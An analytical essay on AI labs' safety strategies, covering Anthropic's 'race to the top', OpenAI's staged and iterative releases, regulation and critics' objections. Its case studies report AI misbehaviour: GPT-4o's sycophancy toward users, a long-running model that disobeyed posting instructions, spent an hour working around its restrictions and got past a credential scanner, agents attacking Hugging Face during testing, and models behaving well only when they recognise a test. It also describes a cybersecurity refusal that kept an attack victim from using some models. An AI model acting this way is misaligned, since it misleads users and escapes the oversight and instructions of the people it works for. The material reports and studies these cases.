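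The rule doesn't explain why any company would go first. Anthropic funded interpretability for years without any commercial return, and at the start no company had shown that the practice would attract recruits. Someone has to pay before there are any gains, so the race to the top needs at least one company that cares about safety for its own sake or is willing to spend money for a distant, uncertain reward. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead to stay true to its mission. If it stopped, rivals would have no new practices to match.

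Developers need more than an example to adopt costly practices such as pausing. If every developer paused at once, each would lose less than if it paused alone, because nobody could take its customers in the meantime. But any one of them could gain a three-month lead by secretly carrying on, so the others would need a way to detect cheating and penalize it.

Amodei's proposals are consistent with this. He saw embedded evaluators, which one company can adopt alone, as the key to verifying any promise about pace. But he thought limits on progress would need coordination across the industry and, in some cases, government support. Version 3.0 of the RSP similarly separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

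Anthropic has since taken at least one expensive step alone. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reported that the company had delayed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay is costly and public, so it is a good test of the rule, which predicts that most rivals won't follow without a law or an agreement.

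### Why a leader has more influence, and what it costs

Amodei says the race to the top works better for the company in the lead, because a leader can do more to pull the others up. He adds in a footnote that it still works to some extent for a company further back.

The first claim makes sense. Job candidates and customers are likely to compare any developer with the best one. If a struggling company adopts a strict practice, rivals can blame the practice for its problems, but they can't use that argument against the leader, whose success is evidence that a company can afford to develop AI carefully.

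The adoption rule shows one reason why a lead also speeds up the field, a tension that Amodei concedes. When the leader releases a better model, every other company loses more customers for each month it waits, so D rises for all of them. Rivals therefore become more willing to copy practices that take no time, such as publishing a policy, and less willing to copy slow ones, such as longer testing. If the most important safeguards are slow, a lead could even reduce their spread.

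Anthropic used to put more emphasis on staying close to the frontier without advancing it. In 2023 it said that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable. It had also held back the first Claude until publicly available models were closer to it in capability. That approach suited the original argument, since a company can study large models without having the best one. An argument based on influence also gives a company a reason to want the lead.

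Amodei's footnote matters because if a company in second place keeps most of the influence and speeds up the field less, then second place is better for safety. Mowshowitz makes this objection and also considers Anthropic's idea of the "top" woefully inadequate. He thinks the company encourages a race to superintelligence in return for safety standards that are too low anyway.

Anthropic's best reply is probably that many companies already push for speed and few push for safety, so its presence speeds up the race only a little but could raise the safety standard a lot. This reply assumes that rivals would move nearly as fast without Anthropic. It gets weaker the further ahead Anthropic is, because a company with a large lead sets the pace.

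### The California effect

Governments have also faced the question of whether competition raises or lowers standards. Vogel and Kagan (2002) contrast two patterns in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*. In the "Delaware effect", American states relaxed their company law to attract businesses that could register anywhere, with Delaware attracting the most. In the "California effect", an idea David Vogel introduced in 1995, a large, rich market sets strict rules that foreign firms have to meet to sell there. Having paid to adjust, those firms want the same rules at home, because making one kind of product is cheaper and stricter rules hurt competitors that haven't adjusted.

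There is evidence that strict standards in one market can spread to others. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* reports evidence consistent with this among developing countries that export cars to places with stricter emission standards. A Scholars Strategy Network brief (2013) noted that multinational firms, including American ones, were adopting European product standards for everything they sold worldwide.

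The most important condition doesn't hold for Anthropic, which can't keep a rival's model off the market. It can only make its own practices attractive, which is weaker than a ban. Governments can ban models. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and Anthropic says that voluntary policies like the RSP helped to inform those rules. If so, the company's example may matter most where it becomes part of the law in a market that developers need.

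The savings from having one product for every market apply only to some safety measures. Training a frontier model is so expensive that a developer is unlikely to train a separate one for each jurisdiction, so any safety work done during training reaches every market. Filters added afterwards are easier to switch on for some customers and off for others. Documents are even easier to vary. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a separate framework, alongside its RSP, to comply with California's law.

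Cost matters here, as it does in the adoption rule. Vogel and Kagan cite the World Bank researcher David Wheeler, who attributed the absence of a race to the bottom on pollution partly to the modest cost of controlling it. Screening a model's answers for help with biological weapons may also cost little, but a long pause in training is expensive, so the record on pollution gives little reassurance about pauses.

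The largest market also has to prefer strict rules. Vogel and Kagan, drawing on the political scientist Miles Kahler, note that rich countries may favour looser rules in fields such as finance and telecommunications, partly because of their own firms' influence, and then export those rules. The same could happen with AI. In February 2026 Anthropic complained that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth.

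One condition of Vogel's model clearly does hold. The model relies on alliances between "Baptists", who want a strict rule for its own sake, and "bootleggers", who profit from it. Anthropic is arguably both, since it says it believes in the rules it recommends and has already paid to meet many of them. Amodei acknowledges that the company's support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture, meaning that a firm shapes the rules to suit itself. In the California effect, this kind of self-interest helps strict standards spread, but it doesn't make them the right standards, and a company could easily come to favour the safeguards it is good at.

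The idea may apply to how firms and countries behave as well as to their products. Greenhill and his co-authors found that a country's labour rights depended on whom it traded with rather than how much it traded. By analogy, Anthropic should have the most influence on companies that hire the same researchers and sell to the same cautious customers, and the least on developers that recruit elsewhere or give their models away.

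## The case against both claims

Critics object to the two claims for opposite reasons. Some think OpenAI releases its models too freely, and others think it holds too much back. Some of Anthropic's critics worked there until 2026.

Some of the objections concern facts, such as whether one company's lead makes its rivals move faster, and evidence could in principle settle them. Others concern how much risk is acceptable and who is entitled to accept it. Two people who both put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 per cent can still disagree about whether a company may take that chance, and evidence from past releases will not resolve their disagreement.

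### GPT-2 and the burden of proof

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, was closely involved in deciding how to release GPT-2. In a March 2025 document, OpenAI attributed its caution in 2019 to its old belief that AGI would arrive suddenly. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that Brundage praised most of the document but accused the company of rewriting this part of its history. He said that none of the caution was based on a belief in sudden AGI. OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, which he called "100% consistent" with iterative deployment.

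OpenAI's own writing from the time supports him. Its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported that the company had talked to more than five groups that had replicated the model, and that other developers, including Hugging Face, had adopted similar staged releases. OpenAI seems to have been learning from a gradual release rather than rehearsing for a sudden leap to AGI.

Brundage cared about the history because he thought OpenAI was drawing a rule from it. In his reading, the company was treating concerns as alarmist and would keep shipping unless it was shown overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He called this "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems".

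The choice of rule matters most when there is little evidence either way, as is normal with a new model. In February 2019 nobody knew whether people would use GPT-2 to flood the internet with fake text. A developer that releases unless it has evidence of danger would have published everything at once, while one that holds back until it has some evidence of safety would have released the model in stages. The staged release delayed researchers' access to a harmless model by some months. If the model had been dangerous, publishing everything at once could have done much more harm than that delay.

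Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who was at OpenAI in 2019, has argued that caution can also be a mistake. Five years after GPT-2, he described the trouble with using "imagined future risks" to justify present policy (Willison, 2024). He was mainly worried about governments, which rarely give up a power once they have it. His point is compatible with Brundage's, because a company can lift its own restriction within months if the fear proves unfounded, while a law may last for decades. Weaker evidence therefore strengthens the case for precautions that are easy to reverse.

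OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment on Brundage's criticism. OpenAI conceded much of his point for the most advanced models when it proposed capability thresholds in November 2026, because developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before going further. Brundage seems to be right about the historical facts, but who should bear the burden of proof depends on how much risk is acceptable.

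### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Developers can learn from mistakes only if they survive them. Mowshowitz makes this objection in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, though he accepts that making models available is helpful on balance for now, given proper precautions. He expects "phase changes", points at which precautions that used to work fail or no longer match the threat. He also thinks it quite likely that safety methods will fail just as failure becomes far more dangerous, because greater capability causes both. And since AI is improving exponentially, a developer that waits for visible harm before responding will respond too late.

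A record of releases without disaster is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If every release had a 26 per cent chance of ending in disaster, a developer would still get through ten releases without one about one time in twenty, so ten good outcomes can't confidently rule out a risk that high. By the same standard, a hundred good outcomes would be compatible with a risk of about 3 per cent per release. These calculations assume that all the models are equally dangerous. If each is more capable than the last, the record is even weaker evidence about the next one.

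Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Fortune that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little each time, but that OpenAI's new systems may differ significantly from its old ones. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, objected that gradual rollouts may expose the public to harmful capabilities before anyone has fully mitigated them, which he called "reckless experimenting on the public". His objection would hold even if the rollouts usually went well, because the people who bear the risk did not agree to it.

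OpenAI acknowledges that some mistakes are permanent. In March 2025 it listed "irrecoverable loss of human thriving" among the possible outcomes and wrote that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise. But for the worst harms it plans to establish safety before release, so iterative deployment contributes least to preventing them.

OpenAI has also argued that use can reveal dangers while they are still small. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving a limited group inside the company access to a model trained for very long tasks. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured, so the company paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. It concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The episode is a good argument for small steps, but the users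 were insiders and OpenAI could recover from the failures.

Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment only if the developer also uses it to learn when to stop. Whether a warning will come before the first irreversible failure is a factual question, but whether a company should proceed without knowing the answer depends on how much risk is acceptable. The worse the failure would be, the less it matters that a warning will probably come.

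### Who decides when society adapts

Advocates of open models, whose weights anyone can download, have the opposite complaint. In 2019 one AI publication published an open letter urging OpenAI to release GPT-2, arguing that the model's importance outweighed its risks. More broadly, they object that under gradual release society adapts on the company's timetable, and only to the abilities the company has enabled. Outside researchers can't study a model's internals without its weights, and users can't remove filters that interfere with legitimate work.

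The strongest recent example comes from the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, the company could not use Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable models to analyse the attack because their guardrails restrict questions about cybersecurity. It used GLM, an open model, instead. A safeguard against attackers therefore also kept a victim from using these models to investigate an attack when delay was harmful.

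Developers answer that they can withdraw a model that runs on their own computers but not one that people have downloaded. Mowshowitz makes this point about GPT-2. The release turned out to be harmless, but he says OpenAI did it in stages to find that out while it could still turn the model off. For the same reason, he thinks a developer that keeps control of its models can responsibly release them much more aggressively than one that publishes weights.

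A restricted release could also have solved Hugging Face's problem if Anthropic had already approved the company as a defender. But Anthropic would still have decided who counts as a defender, which is what advocates of open models object to. Whether open weights help defenders more than attackers probably differs between software, where a defender can patch a flaw quickly, and biology, where a vaccine takes much longer. Evidence about attacks can help answer that factual question, but it can't settle whether a private company has the legitimacy to choose the defenders at all.

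### Safer is not the same as safe enough

The race to the top puts pressure on developers to be safer, but it does not ensure that all of them are safe enough, and one careless developer could cause a catastrophe.

Suppose, as an invented example, that five developers each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 9.6 per cent. If four of them follow Anthropic's example and cut their own risk to 0.5 per cent, the total falls to about 3.9 per cent, but the fifth developer accounts for about half of the remaining risk. A law that made it meet the same standard would bring the total down to about 2.5 per cent.

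Anthropic accepts this objection. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports Amodei's warning that nobody should trust big technology companies to regulate themselves. According to the Greek site InfoCom, he also argued that one company going back on its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. Anthropic and its critics therefore largely agree that the race to the top is not sufficient, but they disagree about whether it helps.

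Mowshowitz's objection that Anthropic's "top" is too low would hold even if every rival copied Anthropic perfectly. In the example above, the yearly risk of catastrophe is 2.5 per cent when all five developers have reached the top, which adds up to 22 per cent over ten years. The objection doesn't depend on these figures, but they show how an industry could be unacceptably dangerous even after every developer has reached the top.

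In his commentary on Amodei's November essay, Mowshowitz says that Amodei has to believe operational excellence and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. He complains that Amodei asserts this with little argument. Amodei wrote that the right choices can make the risks "very small" and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei expects to find this out in time.

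The danger posed by a model built to Anthropic's standards is a factual question, though a very hard one. But people inside the company have also described risks that many outsiders would never accept. Olson reports in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science work, said he saw a more than 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. Someone who accepts this estimate could think that Anthropic should keep building because the risk would be higher without it, or that no company should help to create a danger of that size.

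Olson calls Anthropic's reasoning "unfalsifiable circular logic". In June 2026 the company said that slowing down AI's self-improvement would be good, but not if it let "the least cautious actors catch up technologically". There will always be somebody less cautious, so without further detail this argument could justify any speed. The argument would be testable if Anthropic said how far behind those actors were and how much of its lead it was prepared to give up.

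Anthropic's lead over its competitors may be small. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) suspects that Anthropic plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control and then use up its lead doing alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. CA23 also accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices, so someone can believe much of the race-to-the-top claim and still reject Anthropic's strategy.

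### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers and later led an internal research infrastructure team. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), published on 26 November and updated on 1 December, explains why an early employee came to doubt that the world was better off with Anthropic in it.

Zarkesh's argument doesn't depend on anyone acting in bad faith. If Anthropic's staff believe that their company is more likely than its rivals to do good, then keeping it ahead seems altruistic. A safety measure that might lose Anthropic its lead then seems bad for the world as well as for the company. Zarkesh was disturbed by how hard it was to justify any decision that risked falling behind, and describes the company's strategy changing as a result. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on capabilities at all, then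 planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing towards AI that improves itself as desirable.

Zarkesh, a former employee, believes Anthropic has significantly sped up the race by advancing the frontier, giving Chinese developers a model to distil (use its answers to train their own models), and adding to the pressure on OpenAI and Google. The letter doesn't measure the effect.

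The letter's more original argument is that Anthropic has an incentive to think badly of its competitors, because it justifies pushing ahead largely by saying that it can't trust anyone else to lead. If it came to see them as responsible, it would find its own speed harder to defend. Zarkesh says this applies to individuals too, since people who see themselves as altruists find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful.

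This matters because an agreement to slow down would depend on trust. Even with outside evaluators, each company would have to believe, in ambiguous cases, that the others were following the spirit of the agreement. Zarkesh praises OpenAI for publishing its models' perplexity losses, which reveal how quickly its underlying models are improving, without any assurance that competitors would do the same. OpenAI may favour this measure because it suits its own position, as the letter acknowledges, and it is only a rough guide to how much harm a model can do. But every measure will be open to reasonable objections, and Zarkesh fears that Anthropic will struggle to separate these from its commercial interests.

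If this is right, the belief that motivates Anthropic to set an example also undermines the race to the top, because it makes the most demanding safeguards harder to spread. A company's example can spread visible practices that are easy to adopt, but rivals are unlikely to copy a long pause without an agreement.

However, a company with an incentive to distrust its rivals may still be right to distrust them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and a competitor could reasonably worry about that without any commercial motive. Zarkesh also gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for recent sacrifices, including the delay to its next training run, and thinks the company is now in an extraordinary position to influence AI for the better.

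Amodei's essay of 30 November came out four days after the letter and covers some of the same ground. He says Anthropic has surely made many mistakes in balancing its influence against the speed it adds to the field, but its record validates the strategy. He also welcomed a new hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents, and his plan calls for coordination between companies and between countries. This counts against the charge that Anthropic opposes cooperation in general. A better test will be whether it accepts terms that leave its competitors better off.

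### Do safety rules protect the companies that ask for them?

Other critics worry less about AI than about the power of the companies building it. President Trump responded to Amodei's September essay by asking when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in the New Indian Express offers an answer from the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries, as a rule, acquire the regulation that governs them.

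*The American Conservative* describes how this could happen with AI. Established companies can afford lawyers and auditors that a start-up may not be able to afford. Rules on open models could remove the cheapest competition. A limit on the pace of progress would let the leading companies spend less on training without fear that a more aggressive rival would overtake them. Amodei wants a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies can discuss safety. The magazine compares this with the plans of Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric during the Great Depression, who wanted government-backed trade associations to keep prices high. It also compares Amodei's evaluators with the published rates that railway cartels used to catch members who secretly cut their prices.

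American legislators have answered the point about start-ups by proposing duties that depend on a company's size. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a House draft that places binding requirements on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that the FRONTIER bill would require every developer that trains a model above a certain amount of computing power to be transparent and report incidents. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework and pay for an annual independent audit. Only the largest, roughly five companies, would have to retain an outside organisation for continuous assessment. A law like this would put most of the burden on the incumbents.

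Size thresholds don't answer the point about pace, but a speed limit would not simply help the leader either. Smaller companies could catch up with a leader that had to slow down, though none of them could overtake it if the same limit applied at the frontier. The magazine's account of the motive is also weaker for Anthropic than for OpenAI. It says the companies want relief from their losses, but Anthropic had managed two profitable quarters in a row by September 2026, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

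Whether a given rule keeps competitors out is a factual question that depends on the details of the law, but people can agree on the answer and still disagree about whether to accept less competition in return for less risk. Some people who fear AI would be glad to have fewer companies building it, while critics of monopoly would see that as a danger in itself.

### Whether voluntary safety delays the law

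People who want binding law or a complete halt often see both claims as substitutes for those measures. A busy legislator may conclude that the problem can wait if a company releases its models gradually, publishes a safety framework and invites evaluators in. Chaudhry saw OpenAI's approach to safety in 2025 as part of a broader push to minimise government oversight. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make the risks worse, but asks why the head of the company winning the race should decide how fast it goes.

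In September, the only step Anthropic promised to take alone was to let outsiders watch it. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that slowing down always depended on others. Anthropic has since delayed a training run by itself, which partly answers this criticism, but a voluntary six-week delay is still different from one that a government can enforce. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused the two of "gambling with our lives", according to Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*. For someone who holds that view, better practices at the companies matter only if they stop the race.

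The companies reply that voluntary practice and law are complements, since a law can bind developers that ignored a good example. In June 2026 Amodei asked that the government be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail mandatory safety tests, and compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*). In November he added that federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. A company that only wanted to look responsible would have little reason to ask for these terms.

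OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules the same June. A reviewer in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) noted that the blueprint's obligations form a sequence with unstated prerequisites, although they read like a list. A company can therefore sincerely support such a law while knowing that it will not bind anyone for years. Amodei similarly argues for acting in the meantime, because he expects AI to become enormously powerful in the several years that Congress may need.

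American legislation had largely stalled by the end of November 2026, according to Stanton. This could be because voluntary measures were taking the pressure off Congress, but Trump's opposition to regulation would explain it just as well. Democrats take control of both houses in January, and the companies' responses to bills that could pass will be better evidence than their essays.

Amodei disagrees more fundamentally with those who want a halt. He calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined. The question is useful because it separates Amodei's doubts about whether others would stop from his view that nobody should stop.

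In his September essay, Amodei argued that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, and he compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. An advocate of a halt could reply that governments might have used the time since 2023 to work out how to verify an agreement, which doesn't require a powerful model. That work is unfinished. Amodei's model for a speed limit is the SALT treaties, which capped nuclear missiles that satellites could count. *The New Indian Express* objects that a data centre training its own successor looks the same from the outside as one answering questions about recipes. A global halt would face the same problem.

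## What developers have learned from releasing models

Supporters and critics of gradual release mostly agree that developers learn something from public use. They disagree about how much of it developers could have learned from a smaller group first. OpenAI has published accounts of what surprised it since 2019, so for several models we can compare what the company expected with what it found, and ask who was using the model at the time. OpenAI wrote most of these accounts and chose which surprises to describe, although some are unflattering.

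### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. It predicted that people could use such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into revealing passwords or sending money). It published a much smaller version and withheld the full model, its training data and its training code.

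OpenAI released the model in steps, as Brundage says, but it worked out the steps along the way. In February it promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it announced a "staged release", which MIT Technology Review described as a revision of the company's earlier stance. OpenAI then published successively larger versions and gave selected researchers early access to the two largest.

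The table shows the four versions by number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. OpenAI at first gave slightly lower figures for the three smaller versions. The credibility scores come from a Cornell University survey in which people rated text from different versions.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
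| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

In November, in its *GPT-2 1.5B release* announcement, OpenAI gave the small gain from the last step, 0.19 points, as a reason to publish the full model. In August it had looked at the overall level of credibility instead. It reported that 72 per cent of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles, and said such results made it more cautious. A person had selected the GPT-2 articles, as a propagandist would. The two approaches can conflict, because a developer that only compares each version with the last could approve a model of any persuasiveness, as long as it got there in small enough steps.

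OpenAI also learned that machine-written text is hard to detect. Its detector recognised about 95 per cent of the text from the largest model, but the company thought a working system would probably need an accuracy of 99.9 per cent or more. The gap matters because people write most text, so even a low error rate can produce more false flags than correct ones. Suppose one article in a hundred comes from a machine and the detector wrongly flags 5 per cent of human articles. Among 10,000 articles, it would catch 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and flag 495 human ones, so only about one flag in six would be correct. If both error rates fell to 0.1 per cent, about nine flags in ten would be correct.

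The Middlebury Institute of International Studies, another partner, showed that extremist groups could fine-tune GPT-2 (train it further on texts of their choice) to write propaganda. It tested this with four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

Almost all of these findings came from research partners and OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI learned from public use only that nobody had visibly misused the model. It had seen people discuss GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for doing this and no actual cases. This was useful, though OpenAI admitted that it could not be aware of every threat. A release to partners alone would probably have produced the other findings.

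### The students who copied GPT-2

OpenAI knew in February that other researchers could rebuild GPT-2. It hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give people time to discuss the implications. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling, published their own copy of the largest version while OpenAI was still withholding the original.

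In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated that replicating GPT-2 cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. They argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being difficult to copy, which it wasn't, and that defenders needed large models to recognise the text such models write. OpenAI had also kept its training data private, so the students assembled a substitute dataset. People were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students*.

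*Replicating GPT2–1.5B* describes another, less successful attempt to copy GPT-2. In an *Addendum*, the developer acknowledged that this copy matched the original in most technical details but performed significantly worse.

After the students published their copy, OpenAI no longer controlled who could use a model of this strength. If somebody had then used GPT-2 in a disinformation campaign, nobody could have known whether holding back the official version had achieved anything. Nobody seemed to misuse the copy either, so the lack of visible misuse is fairly good evidence that GPT-2 was harmless but very weak evidence that staged release prevents harm. Other developers had also released larger models by November, but OpenAI said it was completing its plan to give the field a test case of a full staged release.

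The students' copy came at least six months after the February announcement, so OpenAI gained some time. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) says staged release is meant to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt, but warns that it may not reveal every way people could use a model. It proposes a neutral board to choose who gets early access. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing their access if they published unflattering results.

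A developer also has to control the timing of its releases. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before publishing the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that somebody leaked the weights 12 days later. It estimates that serious research into a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

### What people did with GPT-3

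GPT-3 provides the best evidence that a developer needs outside users to learn how its model will be misused. OpenAI began offering GPT-3 through an API in June 2020, at first to a small group, and prepared mainly for political disinformation. With Codex, its model for writing code, it also worried about malware. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI reported that it had stopped hundreds of actors from misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-played racist fantasies. OpenAI had either not thought of such uses or not expected so many, although they are easy to imagine.

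OpenAI also based a safeguard on a wrong prediction. In earlier influence operations, people had written long misleading articles by hand, so OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's answers. It then ran a pilot study with longer answers and found that the limit had little effect on how often users broke its rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts could be the greater danger, because people can use them to make misleading content look popular.

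A small group of trusted partners would probably have missed the spam. Spammers don't volunteer as testers, and an employee who pretends to be one will mostly try things the company has already thought of. But OpenAI found the spammers without opening GPT-3 to everyone. It reviewed customers' proposed uses, limited how much text they could generate and kept a waiting list until shortly before it published its lessons. It needed even less exposure to evaluate the length limit, because it tested longer answers with a small number of customers. The GPT-3 release therefore supports giving supervised access to people the developer doesn't know, which is wider than a partnership and narrower than a public launch.

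The findings are also biased towards misuse that is easy to notice, because OpenAI could count only what it detected. A spammer sends thousands of similar requests, while a competent state propaganda team would try to look like an ordinary marketing firm. OpenAI also gave no breakdown by type of misuse. We can conclude that petty misuse was more common than OpenAI expected, but not that influence operations were rare. OpenAI's claim that deployment taught it far more than research alone could have is plausible, but the company offered no comparison to support it.

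Some of OpenAI's lessons did not depend on outsiders. For example, the company regretted treating GPT-3 as an internal research project and filtering toxic text from the model's training data less aggressively than it might have. It could have avoided that mistake by planning from the start for other people to use GPT-3.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI said this could raise safety concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

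OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had generally done well in its standard pre-launch tests of abilities and behaviour. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, so they weren't designed to catch a model that was too agreeable. The small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test, which compares reactions to the new and old versions, liked it.

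No test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers and launched the update. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

The cause was probably a combination of changes to the model's training. One change rewarded the model for answers that had earned a thumbs-up from users. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so this probably encouraged flattery and weakened the main reward signal, which had kept it in check. The A/B test also relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which flattery tends to raise, so it was likely to miss the problem.

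OpenAI monitored early use of the update for two days. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The public release revealed a fault that pre-launch testing and a limited release had missed. But OpenAI had overruled a warning from its testers, so it already had some of the information it needed. The limited release didn't reveal the fault because OpenAI was measuring the wrong thing. A few thousand users would probably have been enough if OpenAI had checked whether the model was flattering them. The episode therefore supports better tests and more attention to testers at least as much as it supports wide release.

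In 2025, OpenAI saw people using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. Testing before release would probably have missed this, because testers in 2024 could not have shown how people's habits would change over the following year. The company promised to make this kind of use a larger part of its safety work.

Most of the other changes OpenAI announced after this failure were attempts to learn more before a launch, so that it would depend less on public use to find problems. It said it would test for sycophancy and sometimes give an early version to users who volunteered. Problems with a model's personality or honesty could now block a launch even when the A/B results were good.

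Outsiders learned about the testers' warning only because OpenAI published a second account. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to giving short-term feedback too much weight and did not mention that anyone had raised doubts before the launch. Other developers and the public can learn from a release only if the developer reports what went wrong, including how its own decisions contributed.

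### The failures of July 2026

OpenAI tried out a long-running model among its own staff and then had to pause it. The model had disproved a mathematical conjecture. Earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of a sandbox, but this one often kept trying.

In one case, OpenAI told the model to post the results of a benchmark only on Slack, the company's internal messaging system. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions to submit results to a public GitHub page, and spent about an hour finding a way around the restrictions that should have stopped it. In another case, it got past a scanner meant to block it from using a login credential, and openly described what it was doing.

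OpenAI argued that a fixed set of tests can't cover every behaviour, so developers also need to monitor use and be able to pause it. This is convincing, but staff discovered the behaviour in the GitHub case during an internal evaluation of something else. The case therefore supports a wider range of realistic tests, as well as letting people use the model.

The mistake also reached the public before OpenAI could contain it. The company closed the submission quickly, but other participants, including Anthropic's Opus 4.7, had already seen the model's idea and used it in a series of record-breaking entries. The idea was harmless, but OpenAI could not take it back, even though it had not released the model that produced it.

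The monitor that OpenAI built in response looks at the whole sequence of a model's actions, because each step can look acceptable on its own. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures with the new safeguards, they caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged all the actions they missed to be minor. This test mostly shows that the monitor handles problems OpenAI already knew about. The company also reported no serious evasion in the several weeks after it restored access, but it might not know if the monitor had missed a serious case.

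The Hugging Face incident that month was more serious because OpenAI's agents attacked another company. It happened during testing, before any release, so it is not evidence that a model's dangers appear only once the public has access. It is also a problem for critics who want developers to test models for longer, because their advice assumes that testing is safe. An agent that can act on other computers can harm people as soon as its containment fails, even in its first test. OpenAI's September pause covered testing as well as training, which would not have made sense if the company thought the danger began only at launch.

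These cases support limited exposure much more than public release. A model that works around its restrictions will do so for an employee as readily as for a stranger, so a developer can find this fault with a small group and good monitoring. A small group is less likely to reveal misuse, because employees rarely behave like criminals. It is also less likely to reveal gradual changes in how people use AI, such as asking it for personal advice, which may appear only after millions of people have used it for months. The dangers that worry critics most, such as a model that resists human control, are mostly ones a small group could find. Public release is most clearly better for finding scams, bad habits and other ordinary problems, which matter a great deal but are usually recoverable.

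### Replaying old conversations

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, June 2026) describes a method called Deployment Simulation for estimating how a model will behave in use before it is released. OpenAI takes recent conversations between users and an older model, removes identifying information and the older model's last answer, and has the new model write a replacement. It then searches the new answers for bad behaviour and estimates how often each kind will occur after release. Once the model is public, OpenAI can check the estimates against the real rates.

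*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, argues that most safety tests cover too little, use unrepresentative questions and are easy for models to recognise. Recognition matters because a model may behave well only when it thinks it is being tested. GPT-5.2 classed 5.1 per cent of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations and close to 100 per cent of traditional tests.

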